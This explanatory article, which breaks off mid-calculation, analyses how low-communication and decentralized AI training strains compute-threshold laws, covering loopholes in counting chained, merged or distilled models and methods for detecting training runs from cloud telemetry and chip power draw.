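# Governance responses to low-communication and decentralized AI training

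## Why training spread over many sites is a problem for existing rules

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. The biggest models need many thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. Those chips exchange data constantly, so developers have traditionally put them in one building. Since 2023, however, researchers have published methods for training one model on chips in different cities, or on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Over the same years, several governments wrote AI laws that apply above a certain amount of computation. Such laws are easiest to enforce when one company runs the computation at one large, visible site.

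### Why regulators count computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation is six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

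Regulators settled on this number because they can detect compute, measure it and withhold it. The largest training runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, according to Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. A building that uses that much power is easy to notice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that a cloud company can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data, while a test of the model's abilities may require access to both. Chips are physical goods, so a government can block their sale, but it cannot withhold a published algorithm.

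A high compute threshold also spares small developers without a specific exemption, because large training runs are expensive. *Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $70 million, excluding salaries. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more developers every year. Compute is also only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

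The table lists thresholds that apply to a single model. Some proposals also set thresholds for clusters of chips.

| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Consequence above it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Developer reports training and safety tests to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developer notifies the European Commission, assesses and mitigates systemic risks | In force |
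| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developer publishes transparency reports and reports serious safety incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same as California | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ in the draft decree | Operator manages risks and protects users | Act in force since 22 January 2026; threshold unclear |
| Treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 10²⁴ | Ban on training | Proposal only |

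The European duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The EU's 2026 "Omnibus" amendments postponed other parts of the Act but not the rules for the largest models, the National Law Review reports. The American dates are from DLA Piper (2026), which also lists an Illinois law on frontier models that takes effect the same day as New York's.

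The figure in the South Korea row is doubtful. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) takes the 10²⁶ figure from a legislative notice for the decree that fills in the act's details. But according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, the decree that the president signed on 21 January left out the safety provisions announced during drafting. MIRI, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of more capable AI, sets a much lower figure because its treaty would stop such training altogether, whereas the laws only attach duties to it.

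### How separate clusters train one model

Data parallelism is the simplest way to train one model on many chips. Each group of chips, or node, holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After every batch, the node computes a gradient, which is a list of corrections with one entry per parameter. The nodes average their lists and all apply the same correction, so the copies stay identical. These lists are enormous, and the nodes must exchange them at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters that needed about 235,000 such updates. Over a typical home connection, with an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, a single exchange would take about eight days and the whole training 5,000 years. This is why the chips are kept in a single building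 and connected by very fast cables.

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), makes exchanges rare by letting each node train alone for up to 500 steps. Each node then calculates how much its parameters have changed. The nodes average these changes, use the average to update the shared model, and resume training from the updated model. Exchanging once every 500 steps instead of after every step cuts traffic about 500-fold. In the Google DeepMind team's test with eight nodes, the result was as good as with constant communication. Later methods also shrink each message by rounding the numbers coarsely or sending only the largest, and carry the unsent remainder over to the next round.

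### Distributed and decentralized training

Two very different groups use these methods, and Kryś and colleagues complain that policy discussions often treat them as one. In *distributed training*, one organization coordinates a run across several distant sites. In *decentralized training*, many parties contribute hardware and none fully controls the run.

Big companies distribute their training mostly because of electricity. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is very hard to obtain in one place, and they name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models that already trained across multiple data centers. In April, Google DeepMind (2026) presented Decoupled DiLoCo, a system that can use spare chips in different locations and combine different hardware generations in one run. Such a run no longer occupies a single conspicuous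 building, but a government that wants to know about it can still ask Google.

The backers of decentralized training have different motives. They want collectively owned models as a counterweight to the large companies, and Kryś and colleagues estimate that startups in the field had raised around $145 million by 2025. A regulator may have no obvious person or organization to contact about these projects. In the purest design, a peer-to-peer network, the nodes check each other's work and merge their updates without a central server. The run continues when some nodes drop out, so there may be no single point where it can be shut down.

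When Kryś and colleagues wrote, every project still relied on either one server to merge the updates or an organization to tell the nodes what to do. The most open large run to date, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), used a *permissionless network*, which anyone could join without approval. The run still had organizers and a commercial supplier. A central validator program scored the contributions and chose which ones counted in each round, and participants exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage service.

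A run can also be misleadingly labeled decentralized when one company controls it. Cruz's *Orion-100B* presents a run by the startup Macrocosmos as a step toward decentralized AI. The run used 48 chips from multiple providers in five American data centers, all under the startup's direction. By Kryś and colleagues' definitions, this is distributed training, and an ordinary duty on the developer would cover it.

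### How large the open runs have become

Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, used the most compute of any documented model trained over the internet. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual approximation. Its nodes trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed each message more than 146-fold. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. However, LLaMA-2 was released in 2023 and was already old when Covenant-72B matched it.

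Other projects have larger models or more participants, but none has a larger documented total. Orion-100B has 100 billion parameters, yet Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, or roughly 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The blockchain company 0G advertises 107 billion parameters for its DiLoCoX system, which it describes as a training framework, in contrast to Covenant's single training run; a parameter count without a token count gives no compute figure. *Agora* (2026) documents an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 contributed nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards, trained in 40 days. That is closer to the popular picture of volunteers pooling home computers, and it took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, an eighteenth of Covenant's total. (Covenant asked each participant for at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips, which Cruz prices at around $50 an hour. Anyone could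 join, provided they could pay for that.)

Covenant probably used more compute than any earlier decentralized run. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the largest earlier runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the top of that range is higher than Covenant's total. But Lidin and colleagues list the largest of those runs, Consilience from the startup Nous Research, at 40 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens. That works out to 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than Covenant used.

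Of the compute thresholds in the table, Covenant-72B reached about half of MIRI's, a twentieth of the EU's and less than a two-hundredth of California's. No documented decentralized run has yet crossed a threshold that is in force. Epoch AI estimated that the largest earlier runs used about a thousandth of the compute behind frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But decentralized runs have been growing quickly, and the legal thresholds stay fixed as the frontier advances, so these runs could cross the EU's threshold while still far behind the leading companies.

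Models trained across many sites would probably be somewhat weaker than other models at the same compute threshold. Epoch AI cites later measurements, less favorable than the original DiLoCo result, in which going from one node to eight reduced performance as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. A naive extrapolation of this trend to 10,000 nodes implies that decentralized training would need six times the compute to reach the same quality. A compute threshold would then catch decentralized models at a lower level of ability than centralized ones, if it caught them at all.

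### Compute structuring

Enforcing a reporting threshold depends partly on who can see the total amount of computing. *Compute structuring* means splitting or reshaping computing work so that each part stays below the threshold. The term comes from banking, where American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer who splits a large deposit to avoid the report commits the offence of structuring, even if the money was obtained legally.

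A developer can split training over time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes a customer who trains a model partly with one cloud provider or account and then continues with another, so that no provider sees a reportable total. It suggests that providers monitor the rate of computing as well as the total, because they can notice a customer using enough chips to reach the threshold before the total reaches it. This method is not new and does not depend on DiLoCo.

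Splitting a training run in parallel across several providers requires the parts to keep exchanging updates, which was impractical over slow links until low-communication methods arrived. Kryś and colleagues judge this parallel structuring "significantly more feasible than before", but say they do not know how likely anyone is to try it. They think providers would struggle to detect it without sharing information with one another. Cloud companies have no equivalent of the US Treasury office that receives banks' reports and can add them up.

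The remaining form is disguise, where a developer makes training look like another kind of job, such as answering users' questions, and the provider misclassifies it.

A developer has the same obligations under the laws in the table however it splits a training run. Their thresholds apply to the total operations per model, so a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP across ten clouds is still above California's threshold. But structuring removes the outside check on a developer who doesn't report a run. It does more damage to rules that would require cloud providers to report customers or owners to register clusters, because those thresholds apply to each part separately.

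### One site, one owner, one country

Enforcement of the existing rules leans on three assumptions about a large training run, and each has its own set of proposed repairs.

The assumption that a training run takes place at one site is already false for the biggest companies. Regulators could respond by learning to recognize training from network traffic and chip usage, adding up reports from several sites, registering smaller clusters, or limiting the fast connections between chips. These measures suit distributed training best, because regulators can question the company responsible. They are poorly suited to a network like Agora's, and regulating its hardware would mean controlling gaming cards, which millions of people own for other reasons.

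The assumption of one owner fails only in decentralized training, and careful drafting can partly address the problem. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which could plausibly describe a volunteer network. But the act's heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, far more than a volunteer network has. Other proposals would place duties on whoever organizes the network or writes its software, require cloud companies to identify their customers, or add up the compute used by each successive developer of a model. A more radical option is to stop using compute as the trigger and regulate what the finished model can do, or whoever deploys it.

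Existing rules also assume that training happens in one country. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained its 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 on chips on different continents. A law can still cover such training. New York's act, as DLA Piper notes, applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Enforcement is harder, because New York cannot send an inspector to a data center abroad. Responses to this problem include agreements to share information and allow inspections, protection for informants, and chips that report their own location. Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls also keep much of their effect, because low-communication training changes where the chips can be but does not reduce how many a developer needs.

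## Counting training compute when models are merged, continued or passed on

A law that sets a compute threshold has to define which compute counts toward it. That is easy when one company trains one model from scratch. But many developers start with a model whose parameters (also called weights) somebody else has published. They train it further, average its parameters with those of other models, or use its answers to train a new one. The most detailed counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

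### Two formulas and a margin of error

A developer can estimate training compute from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

In the formula C = N × L × H × U, C is the total in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and U the share of that speed the chips actually reach. The Commission's annex applies the formula to a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations a second, and at half that speed the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If chips join or leave during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results, so the formula also works for a network with changing membership, provided someone keeps a log.

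The alternative is the approximation behind the figures for Covenant-72B and the other open runs, which multiplies the model's parameters (P) by its training tokens (D):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Estimating compute from model size and data is probably easier for a permissionless network, because the organizers know both even if they know little about the participants' machines. The result can be close to an estimate based on hardware. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), an April draft, calculates the training compute of one small model both ways, giving 1.98 × 10²² FLOP from size and data and 2.1 × 10²² from hardware.

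Developers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. The draft had accepted approximations only if they changed the result by less than 5%. A 30% error matters near a threshold, because a developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's threshold. If every developer's estimate is within 30%, so is the sum, so the percentage error does not grow as a model passes from one developer to the next.

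### What goes into the total

The European Commission's broad rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It also gives examples of what does and doesn't count.

| Counts toward the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| All computing that directly changes the parameters, including fine-tuning | Tests and safety evaluations |
| Training of all the models whose weights the developer merged or averaged | Training of a parent model used in distillation |
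| Earlier training of weights that the developer used as a starting point | Training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data |

Synthetic data is training data generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts as training compute, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Failed experiments are exempt because they improve the model only through what people learn from them.

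These rules handle low-communication training well. A DiLoCo run is in effect a long series of merges, so every node's work counts, wherever it took place. It is unclear whether the rules count rejected updates, such as those Covenant's validator program turned down. The compute used to produce them probably doesn't count because they never change the parameters, even though the compute used to generate discarded synthetic samples does.

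The exemption for distillation is much more important. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a parent, which is usually larger. Suppose the parent took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the student 10²⁴. The student's total is 10²⁴ FLOP, plus the compute used to generate the parent's outputs if those are not public. It excludes the parent's training compute. The parent's developer may still have duties for the parent, even if the parent never leaves the company, as Andrš (2026) warns developers of in-house models in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

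### When a later developer becomes responsible

The AI Act places duties on a model's "provider", roughly whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market. The duties for models with "systemic risk" begin at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's guidelines add a lower threshold that is not in the act, under which the Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can produce language, or images or video from text. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, is above the lower threshold.

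A provider who keeps training its own model stays responsible for it, and all the added compute counts toward the model's total. Under the Commission's one-third rule, another developer becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that this test never applies to the original provider. The Commission set the threshold as a proportion because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. The new provider's ordinary duties cover only the modification.

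If a later developer does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed amount. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it does not.

The one-third threshold is officially an indication of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the underlying test. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states the rule more categorically, saying that developers become providers "specifically when" they pass one-third. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guide by compliance professionals, objects that some modifications change a model's risks substantially while using far less compute than the threshold.

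### Ten developers in a row

Suppose a company publishes a base model that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten unrelated developers then continue it in turn, each adding 9 × 10²³ and publishing the result. The final total is

3 × 10²⁴ + 10 × (9 × 10²³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and it passes 10²⁵ at the eighth developer. Each developer adds 30% of the base model's compute, and an even smaller share of the version it downloaded. By the eighth step that share is under 10%. Nobody reaches one-third.

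The company behind the base model has the ordinary duties for what it released. The ten later developers have none under the one-third rule. A separate European Commission passage covers later developers who become providers of models with systemic risk, but only if they modify a model already in that class. It doesn't apply to the first eight, who all start from a model below 10²⁵. The ninth and tenth start from a model above 10²⁵, but their additions are far too small to make them providers. The counting rules therefore put the final model over the threshold, but no one has to report it.

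A single developer can produce the same result as ten. If it adds 20% to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the model exceeds the threshold but the developer doesn't become a provider. A larger addition would be less of a problem. If the eighth developer had added 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 43% of the compute used for the version it started from, it would have become a provider. The earlier training would then count toward its total, and the systemic-risk duties would presumably apply.

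The Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, and it could argue that the eighth developer's work changed the model significantly, though that would be hard to argue for an addition of less than 10%. Since August, the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But it still needs a provider for both the designation and the fine. The outcome would also be different if the ten developers were working for one organizer, who would usually count as the provider of the whole model.

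The European Commission anticipated this problem in its April 2025 draft guidelines. Under the draft, a later developer would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if the old and new compute together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer knew the earlier figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The Commission's stated reason was that nobody would have assessed such a model for systemic risk before. The eighth developer would have had to notify the Commission and assess the entire model, including the parts it did not train. The final guidelines do not contain this rule.

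There is no sign that the European Commission has restored the rule on cumulative compute. In May 2026 the Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the version of 18 July 2025. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, has since answered questions about modified models in a separate document. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the document explains how duties change with the extent of the modification and with control over the resulting system. CADE mentions no new rule on cumulative compute.

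### Merging separately trained branches

Suppose three teams each download the same base model, trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and train it separately on different data, each adding another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A fourth party then averages the three sets of weights into one model. If the shared base counts once, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as in the chain. If the fourth party adds up the three models' totals, the base counts three times and the result is 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines do not explain how to treat a shared ancestor, but counting it once seems more sensible because that training happened only once.

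Each team has doubled the compute in its model, so each becomes the provider of its own branch. At 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP per branch, these providers have only the ordinary duties. The fourth party used around 3 × 10¹¹ operations to average three models of 100 billion parameters, far less than the 2 × 10²⁴ (a third of one branch's compute) that would make it a provider. It isn't obvious which branch would be the "original model" for this test, but the answer makes no difference here. Unless the Commission decides that the merge itself changed the model significantly, the merged model has no provider with systemic-risk duties.

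A percentage of compute is a poor test of responsibility when models are merged, because merging takes almost no compute, however much was used to train the parts. If one organization had commissioned all three branches and released the result, it would be the provider, and the compute used for all three would count.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A company therefore cannot stay below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by doing some of the training after the main run. But the law's duties apply to a "frontier developer", which on a plain reading means a single person who "has used, or intends to use" more than that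 much compute to train the model.

This leaves a wider gap than the European rule does. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an unrelated company trains it further with the same amount, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁶, but neither company has used enough to qualify. The second company would easily exceed the European one-third threshold. A court might read the California law more broadly, since the count includes the "original training run" without specifying whose. The law also requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and the commentary *More on SB 53* asks who would have to publish it when an unaffiliated third party makes the modification.

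New York adopted California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them. New York's definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert", which might allow regulators to add up the training compute used by a coordinated network, but it would not easily fit strangers who build on each other's published weights.

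Under the earlier version of New York's law, a student model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). This meant nobody had to work out how much of the parent's training to add to the student's. The March amendments removed this rule. California's definitions do not mention distillation, and the EU expressly leaves out the parent's training, so a student with a small training run of its own now stays below all three thresholds.

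### Proposed amendments

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed changes to the American and European thresholds five months before the Commission's guidelines appeared. They would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They derive the figure from a published scaling law, which relates a model's prediction error to the compute used to train it. Random variation in the error is about 1%, so they look for an improvement of 2% to be confident that a model has really become better. With the exponent of 0.15 that they use, this requires

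0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

The words "in the aggregate" would help with the chain of ten. The additions total 30% of the base after the first step and 300% after the last, so all of them would count. However, the paper's example has a single developer extending its own model, and the rule was written for the US executive order on AI, which had been revoked the month before. The rule would need an extra sentence saying that the aggregate includes other people's work and that whoever crosses the threshold has to report.

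They chose a percentage to spare ordinary users of open models. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, and when they wrote, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They also argue that only large organizations could afford to exceed 15%, which would cost more than $15 million for a model of 10²⁶ FLOP. That argument is weaker at the EU's threshold. At the prices in *Training Compute Thresholds*, 15% of the compute used to train a base model of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $300,000, which a small company could afford. A 15% cut-off would also miss some effective modifications. The paper cites a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute.

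Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to assume that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model reduce the compute a developer needs by a factor of up to about ten. The evidence for a factor that large is mixed. Some of it measures how much smaller students are than their parents, rather than how much compute they save at equal performance. In the one direct comparison they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. The choice of factor would decide many cases. A student trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count as 7.5 × 10²⁴ with the smaller factor, below the EU's threshold, and 3 × 10²⁵ with the larger, above it. The Commission avoided the problem by adding nothing for the parent's training, which is simple to apply but ignores a real saving.

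Two other practices also complicate the count. Developers can enlarge a trained model instead of starting again, which saves an estimated 20% to 76% of the compute. They can also let a finished model compute for longer on each question. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per question can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute, but users often decide how long a model runs, long after the developer has had to report a total. With enough corrections of this kind, developers can no longer simply measure the total, and some critics would rather replace compute as the trigger.

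### Whether a developer could know a model's history

Any rule that adds up compute across successive developers depends on the later ones knowing how much the earlier ones used. A developer who downloads a model can count its parameters from the file, which gives P in the second formula, but the file does not show D, the number of training tokens. Many open projects publish that number, as Covenant did, which lets the developer make a fair estimate in a minute. Without it, the developer has little basis for an estimate. Endal and colleagues report that businesses find it difficult to estimate the original compute without the supplier's help, and that suppliers often communicate poorly.

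European documentation duties leave gaps in the record of training compute. According to the European Commission's summary, a provider must record the compute it used and give that record to the AI Office on request, while the separate documents for companies that build on the model cover its intended uses, technical specifications and training data. Free and open-source models below the systemic-risk level are exempt from both requirements, and unrelated developers are most likely to continue training these models. A developer who adds less than a third of the original model's training compute isn't a provider and doesn't have to record anything. In the chain of ten, the law might not require anyone to record a compute figure.

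A draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers who released a model that others could fine-tune to give those others enough information to check whether they had reached the bill's fine-tuning threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the clause in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. A similar duty in Europe would fit well with the rule the Commission dropped. If every release came with a compute figure, the eighth developer could reasonably be expected to know that its work would take the model past 10²⁵ FLOP.

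A single running total would be enough when each model is trained from the one before it, but not when models are merged, because whoever merges them has to know which ancestors they share to avoid counting the same compute more than once. The record would need to name the weights the developer started from and list the compute added at each step, including compute used to generate any non-public synthetic data. An honest developer could provide this in a few lines of the description that usually accompanies a release. The record would be hard to verify, however. A regulator could compare the stated figure with the model's size and performance, which might expose a gross understatement, but could not reconstruct the true number from the weights. One false or missing entry early on would also distort every later total.

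The Commission's existing default gives developers some reason to ask for the missing figures. In the chain of ten, a developer who knows that the base model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP can add almost 10²⁴ before becoming a provider. If the developer can't find out or estimate that figure, a fixed limit of 3.3 × 10²² applies, and adding 9 × 10²³, which is 27 times the limit, would make it a provider. The dropped rule would have had the opposite effect near 10²⁵, because a developer who knew the earlier total would have taken on heavier duties than one who had no means of knowing it. Requiring the figure to be published with every release would remove most of the advantage of not knowing.

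## Recognizing training from network traffic and chip usage

A developer usually knows how much compute it has used, but a regulator who wants to check the developer's figure or find an unreported run needs evidence from someone else, most obviously the company that rents out the chips. *Workload classification* means inferring from outside measurements whether a computing job is training, *inference* (running a finished model to answer requests) or something unrelated to AI, such as a weather simulation.

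### What a cloud provider can measure

Cloud companies do not normally look at customers' code or data without permission or a legal order, but they collect a great deal of other information, mostly for billing and maintenance. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which draws on interviews with six providers, sorts this information by level of detail.

| Level | Examples | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
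| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes |
| Cluster | Power draw, network traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance |
| Server | Share of each chip's capacity in use, memory traffic | Some do |
| Job | Code, training data, model settings | No |

Billing records are the hardest for a customer to falsify. They also show the most computation the customer could have done, which is what the rented chips can do at full speed. Eight H100s running for a week can do about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or about 10²² with less precise 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast.

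Network records show which chips are working together. Chips in one training job communicate only with each other, so *LLMPrism* (2025), a tool for diagnosing faults on training platforms, puts any two chips that exchange data in the same group. About a minute of records is enough to sort a platform's chips into jobs. The method misses links between chips inside a single server because that traffic does not pass through the network's switches.

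### Why training looks different from inference

During inference, a model processes text in a single forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates the gradient and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An optimizer update then changes the parameters. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), training therefore needs about three times the energy of inference for the same number of tokens. The load from training is also more regular than the load from inference, which rises and falls with users' requests. A large training cluster repeats the same cycle roughly once a second for weeks, and draws more power while the chips compute than while they exchange data.

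However, a single snapshot can be misleading. Of the 286 non-training set-ups that Rahman and Tajdari tried, 101 had a ratio of computation to memory traffic within the range typical of training, so their classifier also uses changes over time.

### A rule with three thresholds

A provider could start with something much simpler than a trained classifier. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a rule that needs little beyond the records in the table:

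1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the job is for. If the customer declares training, the label is "training".
2. Otherwise, the provider works out the job's total operations, its average speed (the total divided by the duration) and the bandwidth between its servers.
3. The provider compares these figures with three thresholds: C for operations, R for speed and B for bandwidth. A job that reaches all three is "training", one that reaches at least one is "potentially training", and one that reaches none is "non-training".

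Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the revoked US executive order. The margin allows for several jobs that together train one model. R should be low enough that training a frontier model below it would take three or four years, by which time the model would be obsolete. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP over three years, R would be about 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is the peak 16-bit speed of about 1,070 H100s. B would match the fastest chip connections available.

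Suppose a climate laboratory rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and uses them at half their peak speed. The job totals 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above C, but its speed is below R. The rule labels it "potentially training", so somebody has to inspect it, even if it has nothing to do with AI.

The rule deliberately errs toward flagging, because Seferis and Fist consider a missed training run much worse than an unnecessary inspection. They also expect inspections to be manageable, because fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training and few customers can pay for it. But reaching any one threshold triggers a flag, and a small experiment on two modern servers with fast links could reach B, the bandwidth threshold. A provider would probably have to stop treating bandwidth alone as enough for a flag.

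The rule can also miss decentralized training at its current scale. Training Covenant-72B took about half of the suggested C in total, and each participant's share was much smaller.

### Experiments with real and simulated measurements

Rahman and Tajdari published the broadest test in June. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the rest were other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second they read nine counters built into the chips, including utilization, memory use, power and temperature. Reading these counters does not slow the job down, but a more detailed profiling tool adds at least 1,200% to its running time.

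Their classifier was 98.2% accurate. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. When they left one chip model out of the classifier's training data, it still classified more than 99% of the samples from that chip correctly.

A cloud provider can read these counters itself. If the regulator suspects the owner of the machines, the counters are less useful, because the owner controls the software that reports them. Remedies include protecting the measurements inside the chip and having the inspector attach a separate sensor.

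In September, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tried the second approach in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200, an Nvidia data-center chip, and recorded 930 five-second traces covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory and its power draw briefly drops. The method requires physical access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site.

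Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe in November. The detector learned only the operator's declared work, with no examples of undeclared training, and flagged anything different. Across 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples containing training. During a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training, typically within three seconds.

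It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time. On a busy chip, the data are compatible with up to six false alarms an hour. An alarm also shows only that the work differed from the declaration, and ordinary non-AI jobs set it off almost constantly. It could suit a facility that a treaty restricts to a few known tasks, but it would be hard to use in a public cloud, where customers run whatever they like.

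A sensor can also be much further from the chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a whole facility's power supply and looked for the once-a-second rhythm of training. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so that rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every facility that was not training AI. The paper therefore combined each day's periods into one decision, which reduced false alarms to 3 in 2,000 simulated days without training.

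Training may be harder to recognize in real facilities, because batched inference and a chip's own power controller can produce a similar rhythm in power use. The team has not yet tested the method on power measurements from a data center.

Deliberate disguise lowered detection in some of these tests, in the worst cases to below half.

Recognizing training is also easier than measuring how much compute it uses, which a compute threshold requires. The energy a chip uses is the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation, plus overhead. The energy per operation varies widely, so the same energy reading can fit very different numbers of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings from A100 chips could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because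 capacity refers to the declared number format, and chips process some formats faster. A verifier with additional capabilities, such as the ability to rerun the declared work, could reduce this to 5.9%. A cloud provider has an easier task because its billing records already put an upper limit on the total.

### Three false alarms for every real one

A classifier that is right 98% of the time can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the alarms would be:

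- true alarms: 98.9% of 100 ≈ 99
- false alarms: 3.06% of 9,900 ≈ 303

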